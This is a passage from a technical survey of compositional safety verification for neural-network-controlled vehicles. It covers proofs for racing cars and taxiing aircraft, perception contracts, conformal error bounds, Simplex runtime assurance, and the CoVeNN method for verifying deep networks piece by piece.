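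The resulting proof covers every track made of these segments, but only for a model in which the LiDAR readings are exact.

### When the stages do not fit together

The second premise fails if the car's position becomes more uncertain with every stage. Suppose each stage halves the car's distance from the middle of the track but can add an error of up to 3 cm. A car that starts within 6 cm of the middle then finishes within 3 + 3 = 6 cm, so "within 6 cm" works as an entry set for any number of stages. If the controller doesn't reduce the distance, 6 cm becomes 9 cm, then 12 cm, and no fixed entry set works. The proof could use a larger entry set for each stage, but the F1/10 car has to stay at least 15 cm from the walls, which leaves 60 cm on either side of the middle. Even if the car starts exactly in the middle, the proof covers only 20 stages.

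Sometimes only the computed set grows, while the real car stays within its limits. The engineer can then divide the entry set into smaller pieces or retrain the controller to make it easier to verify. Ivanov and colleagues repeated their procedure three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded. Once the computed set fits, the error stops accumulating, because the next computation starts again from the entry set.

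A more dangerous failure occurs when the entry set leaves out something that carries over between stages. Suppose a car's brakes heat up in every turn, and the model doesn't include their temperature. A proof that the car takes one turn safely with cool brakes doesn't cover the tenth turn, when the brakes are hot. Adding the temperature to the state would expose the problem, because the car would finish each turn with hotter brakes than the entry set allows.

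Software can also carry state into a segment. The F1/10 mode predictor keeps its previous prediction until one of its networks detects the end of the segment. The verified model includes this stored prediction, but the published entry set covers only position, heading and speed. A complete contract would also specify which predictions may be stored when a segment begins.

### Stages that sometimes fail

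When a camera is unreliable, it may be impossible to guarantee that any stage is safe. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of failure. Its models have finitely many states, including an error state that the system can't leave. They represent the perception network by a table of probabilities estimated from test data. Each stage, called a scenario, lasts a fixed number of steps under one condition, such as bright light.

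A stage has a summary (A, b). For each starting state, b gives the probability of reaching the error state during the stage, and A gives the probability of finishing in each of the other states. Two consecutive stages combine as

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part adds the probability of failing in the first stage to the probability of surviving it and then failing in the second. Suppose there is only one state besides the error state, and the stages fail with probabilities of 1% and 5%. The probability of failure is then

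0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595,

or 5.95%. In this case the order of the stages makes no difference. With more states it can, because the first stage affects where the second one starts.

Watson and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. It estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They also modelled a simplified F1/10 car that always correctly identifies the kind of segment it is in. The table gives the highest probability of failure, assuming the vehicle has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and pointing straight ahead.

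| Taxiing aircraft | Failure | Racing car | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | Four straights | 0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | Four right turns | 6.9% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | Four left turns | 33.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | Right, two straights, left | 51.4% |

One left turn after a right turn and two straights is riskier than four left turns in a row, probably because the right turn leaves the car badly placed for the left. An analysis that gave each kind of segment a single failure rate would miss this. Pooling the bright and dark images would also be misleading, because it gives a failure probability of 30.7% for two stages, about ten times the figure for two bright stages.

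These calculations require a known sequence of stages. For sequences of unknown order and length, Watson and colleagues provide what they call acceleration rules. The entry set becomes a condition φ on the probabilities of the states, such as "the car is off-centre with probability at most 0.1". Suppose that every possible stage, if it starts under φ, fails with probability at most ε, and that φ holds again whenever the stage doesn't fail. Then k stages in any order fail with probability at most

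1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

One example in the paper has two states. A stage fails with probability 20% from the first and 10% from the second. Let φ be the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution that satisfies φ gives the first state a probability of 0.7, so ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which is too low.) The stage preserves φ, so the same ε applies to every stage, and the probability of failure within ten stages is at most about 84%.

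To find φ automatically, the method picks a value of ε and takes φ to be "every possible stage fails with probability at most ε". If some stage doesn't preserve this condition, the method tries a larger ε. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark stages, the bound was 30.6% per stage, which gives 52% for two stages and 97% for ten. For the racing car, the bound was 74% per stage on arbitrary tracks, 13% on tracks without left turns, and zero on tracks of any length made only of straights.

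The bounds can be loose. A bound of 13% per stage gives a bound of 43% over four stages, whereas the direct calculation for four right turns gives 6.9% (although the two figures allow different starting positions). But the bound grows with the number of stages partly because longer runs are more likely to fail. A system with a 1% chance of failing in each stage has a 63% chance of failing within 100 stages. Keeping the total below 1% would require a failure rate of about 0.01% per stage.

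Splitting saves time only when the sequence is long or the engineer wants to check many sequences. Computing the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds, and combining them then took almost no time. PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, took 7 seconds to analyse a sequence of two bright stages as a whole and 482 seconds to analyse a sequence of 64.

Watson and colleagues caution against taking their error probabilities literally, because the models are highly simplified. The models also assume that perception errors depend only on the current state and condition. Mud on a lens would violate this assumption by causing the same error in many consecutive images.

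### Splitting the specification

A specification can also cover a long period, for example "stay clear of buildings for 100 seconds, and photograph the bridge at some point between seconds 21 and 50". Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such requirements by putting time limits on operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Some ways of splitting an STL formula are exact, so the parts together are equivalent to the original. Others are only sufficient: satisfying all the parts guarantees the original, but the parts may be impossible to satisfy together even when the original can be satisfied.

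| Original | Split version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always p, from 0 to 100 | Always p from 0 to 50, and always p from 50 to 100 | Exact |
| Eventually p, between 0 and 100 | Eventually p between 0 and 50, or eventually p between 50 and 100 | Exact |
| Always (p and q) | Always p, and always q | Exact |
| Eventually (p and q) | Always p, and eventually q | Sufficient |
| p until q, where q happens between a and b | Always p from 0 to b, and eventually q between a and b | Sufficient |

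The "or" in the second row allows the bridge to be photographed in either half. If a planner schedules the photograph for the first half in advance, the split is still sufficient but no longer exact, because it rules out runs that photograph the bridge only in the second half.

*Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams* (2020) proves that the split of "until" in the last row is sufficient, but the split is stricter than the original. Suppose a robot must stay out of a room until it has collected a key. The split version keeps it out until the deadline for collecting the key, even if it collects the key early. If the robot must also fetch something from the room before that deadline, the split version is impossible to satisfy, although the original may be easy. Pan, Fang and Ren (2026), in *Optimal Planning and Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*,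 start the "always" at time a instead of 0. If a is later than 0, that version is not sufficient, because the robot could enter the room before a.

A nested requirement, such as "for the next hour, visit the gate at least once in every ten minutes", is harder to cut. A cut at the half-hour would fall inside many ten-minute periods, and a visit on either side of the cut could satisfy them. Pan and colleagues therefore leave nested requirements whole and cut the timeline only outside them.

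Even after an exact split, each part may be achievable alone but not together with the others. A drone might be able to reach either of two distant towers within ten minutes but not both. According to *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021), separate controllers are enough if the parts share only input variables. The two tower tasks don't meet this condition because both control the drone's position.

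For splits in time, entry sets solve this problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition*, consider a task with three requirements:

- One condition always holds from step 0 to step 100.
- A second holds at some point between steps 21 and 50.
- A third holds at some point between steps 81 and 100.

The method cuts the task into steps 0–20, 21–50, 51–80 and 81–100, so the planner never has to look more than 30 steps ahead. This helps because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Each piece must end in a state from which the remaining pieces are possible. The method computes the set of such states for each piece in advance, working backwards from the end of the task. Without these sets, the planner might finish the second piece too far away to satisfy the third requirement.

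*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) splits formulas by their logical structure, without cutting the timeline, and measures the effect on planning time. In one drone mission, replacing "until" with the sufficient version reduced planning time from 286 to 41 seconds. In another, the original took 54 seconds on average, an exact split took 24, and two sufficient splits took 25 and 29. The researchers check whether each part is possible before planning, but acknowledge that a mission can pass this check even if its parts conflict.

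### Checking one step at a time

A system can also apply the chaining rule while it is running. The Simplex architecture combines an unverified advanced controller with a verified baseline controller. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced one is about to make the system unsafe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds assume-guarantee contracts so that components can each have an unverified controller.

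A verified baseline controller can be hard to build. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one by always keeping a safe plan in storage. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
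3. The decision module checks whether the whole plan is safe. If it is, the plan replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the rest stays in storage.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 27.5 m away and needs 25 m to stop. The advanced controller proposes to continue at the same speed for 0.1 seconds. This would use 2 m and leave 25.5 m for braking, so the decision module accepts the plan "continue, then brake". At the next step the advanced controller makes the same proposal, which would leave only 23.5 m. The module rejects it and follows the stored plan, and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

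The stored plan has to remain safe forever, but the module needs to check only a short period if the plan ends in a state known to stay safe, such as standing still. The proof is another induction, because the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the next command, and only another safe plan can replace it. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks with no proof, and developers can retrain them without invalidating the safety proof. If a check takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan.

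Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft and these networks alone, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the minimum separation was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

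The F-16 model had no uncertainty, so the module could check each plan with a single simulation. With sensor errors or wind, it would have to compute reachable sets, which grow along the plan because the stored commands don't correct for disturbances. Computing these sets took about 2 milliseconds for seven simple robots with 28 state variables in total. The 15 aircraft have 240 state variables and nonlinear equations, and the researchers doubt that an existing reachability tool could handle a system of that size.

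## How can a neural network that interprets images be given a contract?

A LiDAR beam travels in a straight line until it hits a wall, so a little geometry was enough to model the racing car's sensor. A camera is much harder to model, because the image also depends on sunlight, rain, skid marks and the camera itself.

A contract for an image network would normally begin with an assumption about its input, such as "the image shows a runway", but a runway, like a red traffic light, is hard to define in terms of pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, report that if every possible array of pixels is allowed instead, verification always produces counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts reject because no camera on a road would record them.

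Most researchers therefore write the contract in terms of the network's output and the vehicle's actual position. Boeing's TaxiNet, the taxiing network from the previous section, shows why this is easier. Its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Its output is two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The aircraft is safe if it stays within 8 m of the centreline and 35° of its direction.

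### Removing the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, model the controller and the aircraft but leave out the camera and TaxiNet. They first check that the aircraft would be safe with perfect estimates. They then let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and compute the weakest assumption about them that keeps the aircraft safe. They build this assumption directly from the model, without the L* algorithm:

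1. Mark every state in which the aircraft is off the taxiway or has turned too far.
2. Work backwards, marking every state that leads to a marked one whatever the network reports next.
3. Forbid every sequence of estimates that could take the aircraft into a marked state. The assumption allows all the others.

Nobody can prove that the camera and the network satisfy this assumption, so a monitor checks each estimate while the aircraft is moving and stops the aircraft if an estimate violates the assumption.

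The coarsest version of the model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and TaxiNet wrongly estimates that it is on the left. The controller turns right, which leaves the aircraft on the right of the taxiway and pointing right. Only a left turn is safe from there, so the monitor accepts only the three estimates that would make the controller turn left. This monitor has seven states. For a finer model with 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop.

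The guarantee covers every possible image in any light, because the proof uses no information about images. Bad light only makes the monitor stop the aircraft more often, though stops are already frequent. With the error rates in the study's appendix, an aircraft that starts centred and straight has about an 8% chance of being stopped within the first two images, and the chance approaches 100% over a long run. In this model, the monitor stops the aircraft in exactly the runs where it would otherwise have left the safe range.

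All the information behind this broad guarantee comes from the model of the aircraft's motion. Each command moves the modelled aircraft to exactly one new position, so the starting position and the commands determine where it is. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface could move the aircraft away from its predicted position, and the monitor would not detect this because it never measures the true position. If the model allowed for such drift, the range of possible positions would keep growing until no estimate was safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption about estimates alone may allow no estimates at all.

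They also compute a version that uses the true position, which is available in testing. For example, if the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right and has turned more than 11.66° to the right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, including two that are wrong but still make the controller turn left. If the network meets every requirement of this kind, the modelled aircraft is safe. The researchers' industrial partner uses these requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

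### Replacing the network with a table of errors

A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), replaces the camera and TaxiNet with a table of error rates. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images taken from known positions and counted its answers. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
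|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers distance from the centreline. At each step of the model, the tables give the probability of each estimate, the controller chooses a command based on the estimate, and the aircraft moves. This model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft becomes unsafe within a given number of steps. The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, and the size of the network does not affect the time.

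The result applies to a distribution of images, and it holds only if the test images are independent samples from the distribution that the aircraft will encounter. The table also only estimates the true error rates. For example, TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft pointing left, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, although a true rate of up to about 0.14% would be consistent with seeing none in 2,101 images. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but these left out the errors that had never occurred, and the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

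To reduce errors, the researchers added a guard that looks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany mistakes. It accepted 82% of the images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and gives up after a fixed number of rejections in a row. With a limit of ten, the chance of giving up is about 3 in 100 million under the model. This assumes that rejections are independent, which would again be untrue if there were mud on the lens.

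A change of lighting invalidates the table. When Watson and colleagues separated bright images from dark ones, the errors differed in kind as well as number. For an aircraft that was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the correct answer for 964 bright images and reported a heading to the left for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. Errors that mostly go in one direction are more dangerous than random ones because they repeatedly steer the aircraft the same way.

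In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu called the first method worst-case analysis and the second average-case analysis. She responded to the problem of unrepresentative data by saying that a system should be safe at least in the average case. She also suggested guards that detect unusual images.

### Perception contracts

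The table records how often the network makes each error. A perception contract specifies which errors the vehicle can tolerate. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that can be wrong by up to 5 miles per hour. The driver can obey the speed limit by keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below it. The tolerance can also depend on the vehicle's true state. For example, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than a car at the edge.

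Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, begin with an invariant that proves the vehicle safe under perfect perception. Let p be the true position and heading, and q the network's estimate of them. A perception contract is a condition PC(p, q) with this property: if the invariant holds and PC(p, q) is true, then the invariant still holds after the controller acts on q. The vehicle is safe if two premises hold:

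1. The model of the environment allows everything that the real environment can do.
2. In every state the vehicle can reach, the camera and network produce an estimate that satisfies the contract.

The proof is by induction over steps. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove the second premise, called conformance, so they rely on testing instead. The premise could also be circular, because the states the vehicle can reach depend on what the network reports. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) avoids this by starting with a crude overapproximation of those states, which can still be enough to prove a much stronger property.

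The invariant has to allow for some error in the network's estimates. Suppose it requires a car to move closer to the middle of its lane at every step. If the car is 1 cm to the right of the middle and the network estimates that it is 1 cm to the left, the controller steers further right and breaks the invariant, although the car is in no danger. The researchers therefore apply the requirement only when the car is far enough from the middle.

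Their tool finds contracts by trial and error. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that includes all the harmless estimates in the training data. A solver then searches for a pair (p, q) that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant, and if it finds one, the algorithm proposes another formula. One contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the middle and pointing slightly back towards it. If the combined error in position and heading is small, the contract requires the heading error to be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6°). The limit applies in only one direction, probably because an error in the other direction makes the car steer harder towards the middle.

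The main experiment used a simulated electric vehicle and 24,144 images of roads with two, four or six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 of them, every training image led to a safe action, and with suitable settings the tool found a contract for all 30. The other ten regions included images that led to unsafe actions. When the car was near the edge of the road and pointing outwards, the network often failed and the car drove off the road. The contracts therefore show where the perception is good enough, but they do not prove that this car is safe.

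The researchers then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives. The contracts correctly classified 99.9% of the network's estimates as harmless or harmful in the 30 good regions, and between 80% and 89% in the others. These figures measure the quality of the contracts, not how often the network satisfies them. Some contracts may also lack a complete proof, because the tool accepts a contract if the solver finds only spurious counterexamples, which the researchers acknowledge does not prove it.

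A perception contract can reveal a danger that does not show in the vehicle's behaviour. In one test image, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road. The mistake was harmless at low speed, so checking the car's position would have found nothing wrong, but at a higher speed it would have broken the invariant. The estimate violated the contract because the contract has to cover every speed in the model.

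The contract applies in any lighting because it refers only to true and estimated positions. But the evidence that the network satisfies it comes only from simulated daylight and dawn images, so it does not show that the network would do so at night.

### Finding the conditions in which a contract holds

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) accounts for lighting. Its system lands an aircraft by detecting known points on the runway, starting 2.3 km away. For each true position, the contract gives a ball that should contain the position estimate. The algorithm learns the ball's centre and radius from images taken across a range of conditions. It then checks that the aircraft would converge on its planned path for every estimate inside the ball. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions and learns a new contract.

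The method produces a contract and the range of conditions it covers. The researchers applied the method to simulated images with varying brightness and sun angle, and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow. It found usable ranges for both sets of images. The contract covers changes in lighting only within these ranges.

Even within the range, conformance is statistical. The algorithm takes enough samples to claim, with a chosen confidence, that at least a chosen fraction of estimates lie inside the ball. A margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples. But the inequality behind this claim applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, while the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. Testing the finished contract on new images would solve this.

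A high fraction of estimates inside the ball may also not be enough, because the proof of convergence assumes that every estimate lies inside it. The aircraft's approach takes 230 seconds at the modelled speed of 10 m/s. At ten images a second and 99% conformance, the aircraft would receive about 23 estimates outside the ball.

Some researchers use contracts in the opposite direction, to infer the vehicle's possible true positions from an estimate. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used machine learning to produce a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while one that used the estimates alone failed. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) similarly uses a perception contract to correct estimates during operation.

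### A contract inside the network

Cheng and colleagues put the contract near the end of the network. They studied an Audi network that reads a camera image and suggests the next point for a car to drive towards. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

A small classifier defines the condition "the road bends right". It was trained to recognise right-hand bends from the values of neurons in a late layer. The verifier then searches for neuron values at which the classifier detects a right-hand bend but the network outputs a suggestion to steer far left. It doesn't need to analyse the pixels or the earlier layers, which contain most of the network.

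If the neurons can take any values, the verifier finds combinations that no real image would produce. The researchers therefore assumed that the values stay within the limits observed on the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They recorded the range of each neuron's values and often the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car warns if an image produces values outside these limits.

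Under this assumption, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove the same for driving straight on, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some other properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance. The late layers had probably discarded that information because the network could compute a direction without it.

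The proof covers any image, including a new one, that keeps the neurons within their limits and that the classifier recognises as a right-hand bend. A change of lighting can break either condition. If it pushes a neuron beyond its limits, the monitor gives a warning. If it only makes the classifier miss the bend, nothing warns the driver that the proof no longer applies.

Cheng and colleagues allow for missed bends by giving the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it. This number can be misleading when bends are rare. If 1% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses half of them, γ is 0.5%, so the guarantee has a probability of 99.5% even though it leaves half of the bends uncovered.

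### Statistical bounds on the error

Since nobody can prove a hard limit on a camera network's error, some recent work uses a limit that holds with a stated probability. The usual tool is conformal prediction, which sorts N recorded errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. The next error is equally likely to have any of the N + 1 possible ranks, so it is within this bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 recorded errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest. The method needs no model of the network, but it requires the new error to come from the same source as the recorded ones.

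A vehicle takes many images in one run, and the bound has to hold for all of them. The simplest solution is to divide α among the steps. For 100 steps and α = 5%, each step needs a bound that holds with probability 99.95%, which requires at least 1,999 recorded runs. Such bounds tend to be wide, so error builds up faster in reachability analysis.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gets tighter bounds by letting them depend on the vehicle's state. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, so a single bound for all speeds would be too loose at low speed. The method searches for a good way to divide the states into regions, computes a bound for each region, and passes the bounds to a reachability tool. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds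 for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), used a simple benchmark in which a car has to climb a hill. The later study adds a small racing car with LiDAR. In both cases the reachable sets were much smaller than with bounds that depended only on time.

The guarantee covers a chosen percentage of runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones. That percentage is an average over all conditions. If one run in ten takes place in the dark, a 95% bound could hold on every bright run and fail on half of the dark ones. If the vehicle later operated only in the dark, the bound would fail on half of its runs.

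*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the taxiing aircraft while it operates. The perception system produces a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A filter called a shield then allows only the actions that are safe in every state in the set. In the experiments, the aircraft was less likely to become unsafe with this shield than with one that used a single estimate.

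Sometimes the shield allows no action. For example, if the aircraft might be either on the right and pointing right or on the left and pointing left, the first case requires a left turn and the second a right turn. The system then has to stop or hand over to a pilot. The intended guarantee also covers only one step at a time. After an allowed action, the aircraft can very probably still stay safe, provided that its perception is perfect from then on. The guarantee also depends on recorded images that match what the aircraft will see, and the shield can alter what the aircraft sees by changing where it goes.

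## Can a neural network itself be cut into pieces?

Cheng and colleagues verified only the last layers of their network, using recorded data to set limits on the neurons' values. If a tool could instead calculate limits that hold for every image in a given set, the proof would cover the whole network for those images without a monitor in the car.

### What a verifier computes

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The region is usually a box, which gives each input number a range. The verifier calculates bounds that contain the network's outputs for every input in the box. If every output within those bounds has the property, the verifier has proved it.

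Most benchmark properties concern robustness. For example, the box might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a dog by at most 1/255 of full brightness in each colour value. The property is that "dog" still gets the highest score. To prove it, the verifier shows that the score for "dog" minus the score for any other class stays above zero. The proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies, not other photographs of dogs, so it is not a contract for a camera.

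The difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps. Many networks apply the function max(0, x), called ReLU, to each neuron. If x is between −1 and 2, a verifier can use the fact that the result lies between 0 and the straight line (2/3)(x + 1). This is an overapproximation, because at x = 0 the true result is 0 but the line allows anything up to 2/3. If the final bounds are too loose, the verifier can consider x < 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. The result is exactly 0 in the first case and x in the second. However, n such neurons can require 2ⁿ cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting into cases, and run on graphics cards.

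A verifier can run out of graphics-card memory even on a small network. Bounding each neuron in a layer can take a coefficient for every neuron in an earlier layer. For two layers of 10,000 neurons, that is 100 million coefficients, or 400 MB at four bytes each, and the verifier has to handle many layers and many cases. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on image classifiers built from identical blocks of layers. Both finished on all ten test properties with nine blocks, but with twelve they ran out of memory on all ten, even though the card had 24 GB. Even a 36-block version has only 706,000 parameters, which take up less than 3 MB.

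### Guessing a contract for each cut

CoVeNN, a method by Duong and colleagues, cuts a network into consecutive subnetworks and uses an existing verifier on each. The contract at a cut is a list of ranges, one for each number that crosses it. CoVeNN applies the simplest assume-guarantee rule along the chain. The proof for the first subnetwork assumes that each input is within its given range, each later proof assumes the ranges guaranteed by the one before it, and the last proof establishes the property. Data flows only forward, so no proof depends on a later one and the reasoning can't be circular.

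CoVeNN chooses the cuts automatically. It cuts between layers, because existing verifiers work on whole layers, and favors places where few numbers cross. It also favors later cuts, which make the ranges more precise, and the largest subnetworks the verifier can handle, so that there are fewer of them. In the classifiers above, each block adds its own input to its output, so a cut inside a block would cross two paths, while a cut between blocks crosses only one.

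The ranges come from a mixture of calculation and guesswork:

1. The verifier quickly calculates a coarse range for every number at every cut. If these ranges already prove the property, CoVeNN stops.
2. Otherwise, CoVeNN searches for inputs that make each number at the cut as small or as large as possible. This gives a sampled range, which is probably too narrow because the search can miss the extremes.
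3. CoVeNN guesses limits between the sampled and coarse ones. The guessed lower limit is L_sampled − F(L_sampled − L_coarse), where F is a fraction such as 1/3, and the upper limit is similar. To save time, it does this only for the numbers with the widest ranges, for example the widest 128.
4. The verifier tries to prove each guessed limit. If it fails, it still reports how far short it fell, and CoVeNN loosens the limit by that amount. For example, if the guess is y ≥ −3 and the verifier can prove only that y + 3 ≥ −1, then y ≥ −4 is proved.
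5. The verifier checks the last subnetwork using the new ranges. If this fails, CoVeNN starts another round, up to a maximum of four.

As with the assumptions that L* learns, a bad guess only wastes time, because CoVeNN uses only ranges that the verifier has proved.

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂. The property is that y₁ > y₂ whenever x₁ is between −2 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. Two numbers, p and q, cross the cut.

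| Ranges at the cut | p | q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Proved for the first half, but too loose for the second |
| Sampled | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | Used only to make the guess |
| Guessed | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not proved for the first half |
| Loosened | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Proved for the first half, and tight enough for the second |

The numbers are only illustrative, since no single value of F gives both guessed ranges. The loosened ranges can be tighter than the coarse ones because the verifier does more computation to check a specific limit than in the quick first pass.

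### How much did cutting help?

The evaluation used four image classifiers and three autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Each network had 20 robustness properties to verify, with a time limit of one hour per property. For the autoencoders, robustness meant that small changes to the image do not change the reconstruction much.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
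|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 10,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 230,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 348,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 706,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total proved, of 140 | | | 95 | 14 | 11 |

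These figures come from the version submitted for review. Duong and colleagues' conference slides give the same totals of 95 and 14.

The published abstract describes this as nearly seven times more problems than existing verifiers, but that ratio depends on the choice of networks, and the researchers deliberately looked for ones that existing tools could not handle. On the six-block classifier, which fits in memory, CoVeNN made no cuts and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT. The clearest result is for the 110-layer classifier, which CoVeNN cut into three pieces. It proved 13 of 20 properties, while neither verifier could prove any alone. Running the verifiers on a processor with 128 GB of ordinary memory did not solve the problem either, because the operating system stopped them or a single pass took more than half an hour.

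With only the coarse ranges, CoVeNN proved 45 properties. Tightening the ranges raised the total for the three autoencoders from 3 to 44 and doubled it for the 18-block classifier, but did not increase it for the 12- and 36-block classifiers. With α,β-CROWN as its verifier, CoVeNN proved only 59 properties. According to the researchers, α,β-CROWN does not fully support one type of layer in the autoencoders. For 42 of the 140 properties, no tool found a proof or a counterexample, so some of them may be false.

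### What a cut loses

Suppose the first half of a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs the pair (x, x), and the second half subtracts one number from the other. The result is always 0. But the contract at the cut specifies only that each number is between −1 and 1, which also allows the pair (1, −1). The contract alone therefore proves only that the result is between −2 and 2.

The ranges in this contract are already exact, so tightening them can't help. The contract leaves out that the two numbers are equal. A whole-network verifier can keep that fact by writing both numbers as the same function of x, and the subtraction then gives 0. A cut can therefore make a true property unprovable even when each half is easy to verify. The room and cooler in an earlier section also failed because separate ranges allowed combinations that never happened.

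Duong and colleagues' experiments do not show how often this happens in practice. The useful comparison would be between cut and uncut versions of the same classifier, but CoVeNN did not cut the only classifier that fitted in memory.

One remedy is to add relations to the contract, such as "the difference between these two numbers is 0". Cheng and colleagues did something similar by recording the differences between neighbouring neurons. But 10,000 numbers at a cut form about 50 million pairs, so the contract can include only a few. Another remedy is to divide the input box. If x is restricted to a range of width 0.1, the two numbers can differ by at most 0.1, so 20 separate proofs show that the result is between −0.1 and 0.1. This works well for one input, but a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

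### Cutting between a controller and its surroundings

Dividing the input box is practical for controllers with few inputs. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use it to check invariants for systems with a neural controller. To show that a condition Inv is an invariant, they have to prove that each step preserves it:

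Inv and controller and environment ⟹ Inv at the next step.

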